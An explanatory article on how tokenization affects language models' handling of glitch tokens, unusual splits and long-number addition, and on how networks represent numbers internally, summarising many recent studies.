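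Tang and colleagues replaced the glitch tokens in each model's input with other tokens that spell the same text, without changing the model's weights. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average. Some of these tokens may never have been undertrained, since shorter tokens make spelling and counting easier anyway. But the figure was still 82% when they counted only the tokens that a model had failed to repeat. This is strong evidence that the token, not the text it stands for, causes most of these failures.

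The choice of replacement matters a lot, though. Tang and colleagues searched for the best split of each token by testing candidates on the model. When they instead undid the last merge, they fixed only 38% to 44% of the glitch tokens in the three models they compared.

Some bizarre replies have causes other than glitch tokens. Hruss's *Opus 5 Glitch Text* describes how the prompt "see the below", followed by a dash, made Claude Opus 5 produce text that looked like other users' prompts. Hruss's best explanation, which doesn't require an undertrained token, is that the model was filling in what looked like an unfinished message.

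### The same text in unfamiliar pieces

Language models can mostly handle a whole prompt split in a way that never occurred in training, even though a single untrained token can disrupt their output.

A tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, but its vocabulary allows many other splits. The word " cat" could be one token, a space and "cat", or four single characters. A ten-letter word has up to 2⁹ = 512 possible splits, because each of the nine gaps between letters may or may not be a token boundary.

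In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models the same questions with the text split randomly and letter by letter, without extra training. The table shows how much of their normal score the models kept on average across 20 benchmarks.

| Model | Random split | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

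These percentages overstate how much performance the weaker models kept, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, which has four options per question, OLMo-2 fell from 59.5% to 30.4% when it received the text letter by letter. It kept about half of its score but only about a sixth of its advantage over guessing, while Qwen-2.5 kept 84% of its advantage.

Still, Qwen's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model depends on the splits it saw in training. Unusual splits probably cause less trouble than glitch tokens because their pieces are common in training data. Single letters appear in initials, formulas and spelled-out words, so they have well-trained embeddings, and only their arrangement is new. Unusual splits can even help. Letter-by-letter input raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters, and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing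 the right description of a piece of code. Regrouping digits also helped with arithmetic, which the next section covers.

Base models, which have only learned to continue text, do much worse. When Zheng and colleagues gave them a prompt split into single letters, the replies were full of errors like "I aam glade tio hear", although some were clearly on topic. They favour the explanation that the model treats the odd split as a sign of misspelled text and continues in the same style. Training on instructions and responses as separate turns prevents this, because the model learns to write a fluent answer whatever the question looks like. The base model's poor output is therefore weak evidence of how much of the prompt it could understand.

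Model size also affects how well models handle unusual splitting. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, gave models school-level maths problems with every character as a separate token. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%, but the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

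Most of this evidence is about English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested 27 languages and found that random splits lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 24% on average, Qwen3-8B's by 11% and Gemma-3-12B's by 10%. The losses were larger in languages whose text the tokenizer already splits into many pieces. Fine-tuning on English text with varied splits made the models more robust in other languages too, so this weakness depends on training as well as on the tokenizer.

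### Putting the words back together

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence that models cope with text split into separate letters by first rebuilding the words, rather than by working with the letters directly.

They gave three models multiple-choice questions split into single letters. After every layer, they compared the list of numbers at each letter's position with the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary and noted the five best matches. If the text contained "France", for example, they checked whether the token for "France" was among the matches, even though the model had received only its letters. The table gives the range over four question sets, with the share of recovered tokens taken from each model's best layer.

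| Model | Normal accuracy | Loss in percentage points | Original tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 81–97% | 4–8 | 96–97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85–96% | 2–9 | 51–55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74–89% | 31–36 | 56–71% |

Finding a word inside the network doesn't prove that the model uses it, so Yang and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that switch off part of a network to see what behaviour depends on it. For each word, they took the direction *w* that the model associates with it and subtracted that component from the numbers *h* at the positions of its letters:

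*h* ← *h* − ⟨*h*, *w*⟩*w*

Here ⟨*h*, *w*⟩ measures how strongly *h* points towards the word. Accuracy fell sharply when the subtraction began in the early layers, but hardly at all when it began late. This makes sense if the model rebuilds the words early, uses them to interpret the question, and doesn't need them afterwards.

Another experiment stopped the letters of a word from attending to each other. Doing this for "France" in a question about its capital reduced the probability of "Paris" from 99.98% to 18%, with "Rome" at 17% and "Berlin" at 12%. The output still reflected that the question was about a capital city, but mostly not which country it named. This experiment is less specific than the subtraction, because it would disrupt any method of combining letters. Blocking this attention in the first five layers also reduced the number of words the models rebuilt.

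Recovery doesn't fully explain which models stay accurate, however. Qwen recovered fewer tokens than Llama but lost far less accuracy. Timing may partly explain this, since Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest too late to matter. Mistral-7B's result is harder to explain, because its recovery looked broadly like Qwen's, yet its accuracy on one set of questions fell from 83.5% to 25.1%, about what guessing would give with four options.

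### Noise between the letters

Zhuo and colleagues wanted to stop people from pasting online exam questions into chatbots. They inserted invisible characters after every visible one, so the text looked the same on the screen, but "the" became six tokens, three of them noise.

For Qwen3-30B without extended reasoning, splitting the maths problems into single characters reduced accuracy only from 94.1% to 91.4%. Adding one invisible character after each visible one reduced it to 43.4%, and adding two reduced it to 4.7%, so the invisible characters did far more damage than the splitting. One worked example of how to clean up the text raised accuracy with single insertions to 78.8%, which means much of the loss was recoverable. When the model cleaned up a problem, it wrote whole words at once instead of copying the letters one by one, which fits well with Yang and colleagues' results.

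The tokenizer did matter in one variant. Inserting a visible capital A after each character cut accuracy to 3.2%, which was worse than inserting two. The tokenizer often merged the A's with neighbouring letters, so the model no longer received the original letters as separate tokens. When Zhuo and colleagues forced every character to be its own token, this anomaly disappeared.

### A new tokenizer for Claude

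Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a new tokenizer that turns the same text into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. A prompt can therefore cost up to 35% more at the same price per token, and a context window of the same size may hold only 74% as much text.

It's much harder to say how the new tokenizer affected the model's abilities, because Anthropic changed the model at the same time. Separating the two effects would take two versions of Opus 4.7 that differ only in their tokenizer, and only Anthropic could train those.

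## Adding long numbers

Researchers can test the effect of token boundaries in numbers without training a second model, because inserting a few commas changes how the tokenizer groups the digits.

The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cuts a long number into groups of three digits starting from the left, and any digits left over at the end form a shorter group. People place commas starting from the right, so the two groupings often differ. The table shows the sum 9200000 + 1234567 = 10434567 both ways, with each group in brackets.

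| | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without commas | [920][000][0] | [123][456][7] | [104][345][67] |
| With commas | [9],[200],[000] | [1],[234],[567] | [10],[434],[567] |

Without commas, the first groups, 920 and 123, add up to 1043, but the answer's first group holds only the first three digits, 104. The 3 moves into the next group, followed by two digits from the sum of 000 and 456. With commas, each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups above it, plus any carry.

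This happens only when the answer is longer than the numbers in the question. For example, in 5200000 + 1234567 = 6434567, the answer is split into [643][456][7], which lines up with both numbers. So only sums with longer answers should cause this trouble.

### Commas and the fourth digit

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested this on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each model 90 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, each preceded by eight solved examples. Writing the numbers with commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

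The results count against two other explanations of why commas helped. Numbers with commas may be more common in the training text, but spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well, and numbers written like 8#302#080 are rare. Commas also add tokens, which give the model more forward passes before it finishes the answer. But when Singh and Strouse put separators between the groups that the tokenizer makes anyway, the number of tokens went up while accuracy did not improve and often fell.

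They then wrote 1,300 new sums, 100 for each possible combination of lengths. In 400 of these, the answer was longer than both numbers, and without commas GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of them right. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong.

The grouping displaces the fourth digit, like the 3 in 10434567. Singh and Strouse hadn't predicted this and found it very surprising. The wrong digits were fairly random, though slightly more often off by one than by other amounts. If the model had worked out the rest of the answer and guessed this digit, it would have been right about 10% of the time, close to the 8.25% it achieved.

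The other 900 sums don't fit the simplest version of the explanation. In 600 of them, the two numbers had different lengths, so their groups didn't line up. For example, 12345678 + 1234567 becomes [123][456][78] + [123][456][7], where the first 123 stands for 12.3 million and the second for 1.23 million. GPT-3.5 still made only 56 mistakes in all 900. It could evidently handle misaligned groups in the question, as long as the answer was grouped like the longer number.

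GPT-3.5 could also add the commas itself. When the solved examples showed it how to copy the question with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the question already had them. It didn't do nearly as well when the examples put commas only in the answer. So the model could regroup the digits but didn't do it within a forward pass.

The effect was weaker in GPT-4, especially in the June 2023 version, and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume is smaller. They conclude that larger models are better at overcoming the tokenizer's grouping.

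Some developers have since changed the grouping. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites this work as the reason the model's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the right, so 1234567 becomes [1][234][567]. Other developers avoid grouping by giving every digit its own token. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models do this, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have tokens for every number of one to three digits.

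### Sums of up to 100 digits

Singh and Strouse expected single-digit tokens to avoid this kind of misalignment, because each token covers only one digit. But models that use these tokens have a different alignment problem.

In a much larger test, Google researchers Bie, Dick and colleagues (*AI-rithmetic*, February 2026) gave seven models 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Both numbers in each sum were the same length. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most models were already making some mistakes at 20 digits.

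Two kinds of mistake were especially common. One was misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For example, 555555 + 123456 = 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum. With shifts of up to ten places either way, a random answer would match about 0.002% of the time, so false matches should be rare.

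The other is a "close carry error", where the model carries a 1 when a column adds up to exactly 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to exactly 10. An example is answering 39 to 10 + 19.

| Model | Digits per token | Share of errors that are misalignment or close carry | Most common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% | 3 places |
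| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% | mixed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% | 1 place |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% | 1 place |

The percentages are shares of each model's mistakes, so they don't measure how often a model was wrong. Most of Claude's mistakes were close carry errors, while most of the mistakes by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were misalignments. Some models also gave answers that were far too long, sometimes by thousands of digits.

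The last column is good evidence that the tokenizer is involved. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o usually slipped by three places and the Google models by one, a full token in each case. Anthropic doesn't publish its tokenizer, but its token-counting service adds one token for every three digits, so Bie and colleagues could infer the grouping without looking at any sums.

GPT-5 also did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, in which case its tokenizer produces only full three-digit groups. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 varied with the same period of three, but those of the models with single-digit tokens did not.

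The short group at the end is a more likely cause of this pattern than the straddling that led to errors in GPT-3.5. Straddling can't explain the pattern because it should be equally common at every length. When two random numbers have the same length, their sum has an extra digit about 60% of the time, whether they have 60 digits or 61. Someone who knew the tokenizer would have looked for a period of three, but might have expected it for the wrong reason.

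Overall, the models with single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often, even though their tokens never vary in length. This may be because they have more tokens to match up. A 60-digit number is 20 tokens for GPT-5 and 60 for Gemini. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may reduce misalignment, but that mixing token lengths removes part of this advantage. The models differ in much besides their tokenizers, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than the comma experiment.

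GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the newest models in the test. Their developers have since released stronger ones, so the error rates may well be lower now. Running code already removed nearly all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, and the few that remained occurred when the model didn't use the code or miscopied its result.

### Why small carry errors add up

Carrying is hard for a language model partly because it writes the answer from left to right, while carries move from right to left. For example, 3456 + 6543 is 9999, but 3456 + 6544 is 10000. Changing the last digit of the second number changes the first digit of the answer, so the model has to work out the carries before it starts writing the answer.

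Bie and colleagues describe close carry errors with a simple formula. Suppose a sum has *n* close carries and the model gets each one wrong with probability *p*, regardless of how it did on the others. It then gets the whole sum right with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model can be very reliable at each step of an addition and still get many long sums wrong. About 20% of columns involve a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has around 15. If the model makes a mistake on 2% of them, it gets 0.98¹⁵, or 74%, of such sums completely right. With 100 digits and 20 close carries, that falls to 67%. To get 99% of the 75-digit sums right, it could make only about one mistake in 1,500 close carries.

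Bie and colleagues chose *p* for each model to match its error rate on sums with exactly 15 close carries, so the formula would fit any single accuracy figure, and the real test is where the first mistake occurs. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting exactly *i* close carries right before the first mistake is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ. This prediction matched the results closely for Gemma 3 and roughly for most of the others. Several models made fewer mistakes than predicted on the last close carry, so their errors weren't fully independent.

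Singh and Strouse's finding that the number of carries didn't affect accuracy seems to contradict this. But they counted all carries, including easy ones such as 8 + 7, and an eight-digit sum has only one or two close carries. With *p* at 2%, these would lower accuracy by about 3 percentage points, which would be easy to miss. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also reports that accuracy generally falls as numbers get longer but doesn't fall steadily as the longest chain of carries grows.

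The few mistakes that GPT-3.5 made when the numbers had commas fit the carry explanation well. Of 25 wrong answers, 24 were off by one in the last digit of a group. That digit depends on a carry from the next group, which the model hasn't written yet. Carries within a group caused almost no errors, perhaps because the model produces all three digits at once. Longer tokens could also help by leaving fewer boundaries for a carry to cross.

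### What the architecture allows

*Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) shows that a network of this kind can add long numbers exactly. An AI agent edited the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to give them a procedure for addition. Both models read numbers one digit at a time, and the tokenizer stayed the same.

The agent could only test its work on sums of up to 12 digits. Even so, the edited models from all ten sessions made no mistakes on a hidden test of sums with up to 30 digits, which included 3,000 sums per session. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model got worse as the numbers got longer, and so did a version given ordinary extra training on the same practice material.

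The procedure can fail when five to eight columns in a row each add up to 9, because a carry may then have to pass through all of them. Random sums rarely contain such a run (the chance that five given columns all add up to 9 is about 1 in 100,000), so the test could easily have missed this weakness.

So neither the tokenizer nor the number of layers prevents these models from adding 30-digit numbers almost perfectly, but ordinary training doesn't lead them to a method that accurate. Bie and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the large models, because theoretical work suggests that networks of this type can represent exact addition.

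Helping a model line up digits isn't enough to teach it a rule for addition that keeps working as numbers get longer. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes models that received explicit labels for each digit's column. The labels helped with numbers one or two digits longer than any in training, but the models still hadn't learned such a rule. Besides knowing which digits belong together, a model has to handle the carries.

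### Does the grouping of the answer matter more?

Singh and Strouse said the ideal experiment would train the same architecture on the same data with different ways of grouping digits. This is too expensive for large models, but Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann ran a version with very small ones in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026). They also varied the grouping in the question and the answer separately, which isn't possible with an ordinary language model because it uses one tokenizer for both.

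They argue that people focus too much on tokenization as a way of presenting the input. During training, a model predicts one token at a time, and the size of that token determines how much it has to work out in one forward pass. For 347 + 231, a model that writes whole numbers has to produce 578 as a single token. If it answers 568, the whole token counts as wrong, with no credit for the 5 and the 8. A model that writes single digits gets separate feedback on each digit. Random guessing would be right one time in 1,000 either way, but the first model makes one choice among 1,000 options, while the second makes three choices among ten.

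To test this, they trained networks with four layers and about 3.4 million parameters on sums with answers up to 999. They wrote the digits in reverse order, so 347 became 743, which let the model start with the units and never have to look ahead for a carry. They trained 720 networks, with 18 combinations of training settings and ten sets of starting weights for each of the four ways of grouping.

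Networks that wrote the answer in single digits learned quickly and reliably, while those that wrote whole numbers did not, however the digits in the question were grouped. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the grouping of the answer causes the difference and that the grouping of the question hardly matters. The results support this conclusion at the settings they chose for the main comparison.

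The paper's table of the best checkpoints doesn't fit this very well. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network at some point in training. The scores below are averages over five checkpoints for each way of grouping.

| Question | Answer | Share of sums exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 1.000 |
| Single digits | Whole number | 0.989 |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 0.986 |
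| Whole numbers | Whole number | 0.853 |

The score depended on how the digits were grouped in the question as well as in the answer. Networks that wrote whole-number answers scored 0.853 when they read the question as whole numbers and 0.989 when they read it as single digits, about the same as networks that wrote their answers in digits. Only the networks that used whole numbers for both the question and the answer did badly, and changing either one to digits fixed most of the problem.

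The two results differ because the best checkpoints came from different training settings. The networks that read digits and wrote whole numbers reached their high scores at a learning rate ten times higher than the one in the main comparison. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights. So writing answers as whole numbers seems to make learning slower or more sensitive to the settings, but it doesn't determine how well a network can eventually do.

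The claim is better supported when the digits are in their usual order. Every selected checkpoint that wrote single digits then scored 1.000, whichever way it read the question, while those that wrote whole numbers scored between 0.87 and 1.00. This case is also more realistic, since people and chatbots write numbers this way.

Baeumel and colleagues also used probes to look for the answer's digits inside the networks just before they started writing. With reversed digits, the networks that wrote whole numbers at once had all three digits available by the last layer, while those that wrote one digit at a time mostly had only the digit they were about to write. This difference depended on how the answer's digits were grouped, so it is probably their best evidence that the output format affects how a network computes, even where the format has little effect on the score.

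It's hard to say how much of this applies to large models. Three-digit sums don't involve matching up long rows of tokens, which caused many of the errors in the Google test. GPT-3.5 also needed commas in the question, and adding them only to the answer didn't restore its accuracy, so the grouping of the input clearly matters to a trained model. With enough training, though, the grouping may hardly matter. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models trained only on addition scored 0.999 with ordinary multi-digit tokens and 1.000 with single-digit tokens. But the score measures how close the answers are, so a model could score this high and still make small mistakes.

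Researchers should know how their models group digits, even if the grouping in the output doesn't explain everything. Baeumel and colleagues examined 120 papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning from four major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers. Another 83 compared models that write one digit at a time with models that write longer groups, without pointing out the difference. The remaining 26 either tested only one type or included models whose tokenizers aren't public. The conclusions of the 83 papers aren't necessarily wrong, and in many of them the effect may be negligible. But if Qwen beats Llama 3 on an arithmetic test, a reader can't tell how much of the gap is due to the tokenizer.

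### From addition to research mathematics

Errors in addition were already a poor guide to the general mathematical ability of the models in the Google test. Bie and colleagues point out that systems from Google and OpenAI had won medals in international mathematics competitions by then. Such errors are a better guide for people, who learn to add long before they learn to prove theorems. Someone who can't add is unlikely to do good research in algebra.

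In a 2022 article, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers, and that an AI that could fill in the details of Fortnow's informal proofs and verify them was a long way off. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow admits to not having imagined that AI would find the proofs itself within five years.

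On November 23, 2026, less than three weeks after that post, Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP. OpenAI released another later that day. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need.

The standard example compares the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with *n* rows, both combine every product that takes one number from each row and each column. The permanent adds them all, while the determinant subtracts half of them. There are *n*! such products, or about 2.4 billion billion for *n* = 20. The minus signs make a shortcut possible for the determinant, so the number of steps grows only as a polynomial,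 meaning a fixed power of *n*.

The new proofs establish that the permanent has no such shortcut. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of *c*(log *n*)^(4/3), for some positive constant *c*. A polynomial *n*ᵏ equals 2 to the power of *k* log *n*, with logarithms to base 2. For any fixed *k*, *c*(log *n*)^(4/3) eventually exceeds *k* log *n*, so no polynomial number of steps is enough. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Fortnow calls this the most important result in computational complexity of the year so far.

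The systems that wrote these proofs are newer than the ones Bie and colleagues tested and may be better at addition. But a high error rate on long sums in 2025 predicted poorly what AI would soon do in mathematics.

One reason is that a proof like this doesn't require adding hundred-digit numbers, and a model that needs to add them can run a program. Another is that a model looking for a proof can try many approaches and discard the ones that fail, while a model writing out a 75-digit sum gets one attempt at each of about 15 close carries, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. Both proofs also have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step, and Aaronson points out that this is a higher standard than mathematicians normally require of a journal paper.

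## How networks represent, add and compare numbers inside

Knowing a transformer's architecture isn't enough to know how it adds. The edited Qwen2.5 models that added 30-digit numbers almost perfectly had the same layers and tokenizer as the originals, which did much worse. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes a similar result for two newer small models, Granite 4.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B. Each model solved 1,193 of 1,200 addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, with numbers of up to six digits, using arithmetic circuits written directly into its weights without any training. In eight of the two models' 14 failures, the original model wrote extra digits after the circuit had finished.

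To learn how ordinary models add, researchers have to look inside the trained network. They have found similar representations of numbers in many models, but they disagree about how the models use them.

### Numbers on circles

Imagine a clock face with ten marks, numbered 0 to 9. If you start at 0 and count round, then 7, 17 and 37 all end up on mark 7, because each leaves a remainder of 7 when you divide it by 10. A clock with two marks separates even from odd numbers, and one with five marks gives the remainder after division by 5. A network can store a number *n*'s position on such a clock as two coordinates,

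(cos(2π*n*/*T*), sin(2π*n*/*T*))

where *T*, the period, is the number of marks. To add two numbers, it can add their turns around each clock. The table shows this for 37 + 48 = 85.

| Number | Position on the 2-mark clock | On the 5-mark clock | On the 10-mark clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 48 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 85 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Each clock works separately and nothing has to be carried. On the ten-mark clock, 7 + 8 is 15 steps, which ends on mark 5.

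These three clocks give only the last digit, so 85 and 15 look the same on them. A clock with 100 marks separates them, but its marks are just 3.6 degrees apart, and a little noise could turn 85 into 84 or 86. The marks on the ten-mark clock are 36 degrees apart, so a network benefits from having both kinds. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains a similar trade-off in a network that learned only to add on a clock with 113 marks, where 55 + 71 goes past the top and ends at 13.

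Researchers look for periodic features like these by putting the number embeddings in numerical order and applying a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each period. A spike at period 10 means the embeddings have a pattern that recurs every ten numbers.

### Addition by rotation

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that ordinary language models add by rotating such clocks. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

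They found that nine values describe each number well inside these models. Eight are coordinates on four circles, two for each, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The ninth grows with the number. A point that circles as it rises traces a helix, so they call this representation a generalized helix.

Swapping one number's representation for another's tests whether the models use the helix, since it could describe the activations well and still be irrelevant to the answer. Suppose GPT-J is working on 12 + 48. Replacing its internal representation of 12 with its original representation of 37 should raise the score of 85. On average, such swaps raised the score of the new answer by 8.34. Using only the nine-value helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. Nine values chosen by a general-purpose method of summarising data raised it by 6.13, and a smooth curve without circles raised it by 3.09. This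 is strong evidence that the circles matter for addition.

In GPT-J, attention first copies the two helices to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into scores for the possible answers. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find how the middle layers combine the two helices. They suspect that the model uses an identity such as

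cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

but they couldn't isolate this calculation. So they have good evidence for the circles at the start and the end, and much less for the trigonometry in between.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied individual neurons, the units whose activity a feed-forward layer combines to produce its output. Many of the important neurons followed simple rules. For the problem 226 − 68, for example, one neuron in Llama-3-8B responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each one raises the score of the correct answer, 158, only a little, but together they give it the highest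 score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between a general algorithm and a memorised table.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems where that rule applies fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It fell less on problems where the rule doesn't apply. The remaining accuracy is consistent with several rules supporting each answer.

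When the model got a problem wrong, its neurons had given the correct answer slightly less support in total than they did on problems it got right. This wasn't because fewer rules applied, since the problems it got wrong had, on average, more neurons whose rules matched them.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

The accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. For example, a neuron that uses the ten-mark clock would respond to every sum that ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would count this as a rule about remainders, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would count it as part of the clock. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with values from a formula based on the helix, the model kept about 75% of its original performance.

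The disagreement is mainly about how general the method is. Rotation would work the same way for every pair of numbers, whereas a collection of rules would fail wherever the rules are weak. GPT-J and Pythia got about a fifth of the sums wrong, which either method could explain, since a noisy clock would also make mistakes. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be only one of several methods. The helix also mattered less in Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of their three models, than in the other two.

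The choice of problems may explain part of the difference. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four basic operations and consider the periodic features only a partial explanation. Kantamneni and Tegmark's results also look weaker outside addition and subtraction. When GPT-J had to divide by 5 or multiply by 1.5, the general-purpose summary worked better than the helix.

Later studies suggest that models do arithmetic with fairly general mechanisms, not just by memorising common strings. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B reuses one base-10 mechanism to add months, weekdays and hours, even though months and weekdays repeat in cycles of 12 and 7. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that neurons in three Llama models mostly follow the same rules whether a problem appears in symbols, words or code, though less consistently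 for division.

If models do rely on circles, multiplication should be harder for them than addition. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for an artificial encoding made of circles. To add, a network can combine each circle of one number with the same circle of the other. To multiply, it has to combine information from many circles at once, which is equivalent to long multiplication. In the paper's tests, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning got 76.6% of additions and subtractions exactly right but only 14.2% of multiplications. With maximum reasoning, it got about 98% of both right. These results fit the prediction, but they're weak evidence for circles because multiplication takes more work than addition by almost any method.

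Deng et al. offer another explanation in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*. They found that models learn the first and last digits of a product before the middle ones, which depend on more of the input. They argue that models pick up easy shortcuts first and never learn the general procedure.

Several descriptions can fit the same network. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) explains models' answers about quantities with units as weighted combinations of simple cues, but says that its methods don't uniquely identify the mechanism. More than one description will probably fit addition too, until someone isolates the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't.

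### A spike without usable structure

Periodic spikes appear in many more systems than any one method of addition does. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found them at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined that had learned from ordinary text. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size summary. The spikes also appeared in GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word a single list of numbers based on the words around it.

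Even a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same spikes, probably because people write round numbers such as 20 and 150 more often than the numbers next to them. A spike in a model's embeddings may therefore reflect only how common each number is.

To find out which models have learned more than that, Fu and colleagues trained several networks of around 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. All used a tokenizer with one token for each number from 0 to 999. They then trained linear probes, which can only weigh and add up the values in an embedding, to identify a number's remainder. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for guessing:

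κ = (accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*)

A probe that guesses scores 0, and a perfect probe scores 100. For remainders after division by 10, a score of 85 means the probe is right 86.5% of the time.

| Source of the numbers | κ for period 2 | κ for period 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | about 0 | about 0 |
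| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |
| Frequency of each number in the text | about 0 | about 0 |

The LSTM's periodic signal at period 10 was actually stronger than the transformer's, but the probe couldn't use it. Fu and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simple example. Suppose a network stores each number from 0 to 999 as a single value,

*e*(*n*) = *A* × (last digit of *n*) + *B* × (the rest of *n*)

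so 347 becomes 7*A* + 34*B*. Let *A* be 5. If *B* is 0.03, all the numbers that end in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those that end in 8 lie between 40 and 43. Nine cuts are enough to separate all ten groups. But if *B* is 50, then 7 is at 35, 8 is at 40, 17 is at 85 and 18 is at 90. The last digits now run from 0 to 9 a hundred times along the line. A linear probe can divide the line into at most ten pieces, so it can't get more than 10.9% right. The strength of the signal at period 10 depends only on *A*, so it's the same in both cases.

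The LSTM has a similar problem. Numbers with the same remainder differ so much in other ways that the groups for different remainders overlap. Residual connections, which let information bypass a layer by adding the layer's input to its output, reduced this problem considerably. The architecture therefore affects whether usable structure develops. Fu and colleagues were surprised that such a simple change helped.

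The two models weren't matched in size or optimizer, the procedure that adjusts weights during training. The LSTM had 232 million parameters and the transformer had 320 million. But a transformer trained with the LSTM's optimizer still scored 72 for period 10, so the optimizer can't explain most of the gap.

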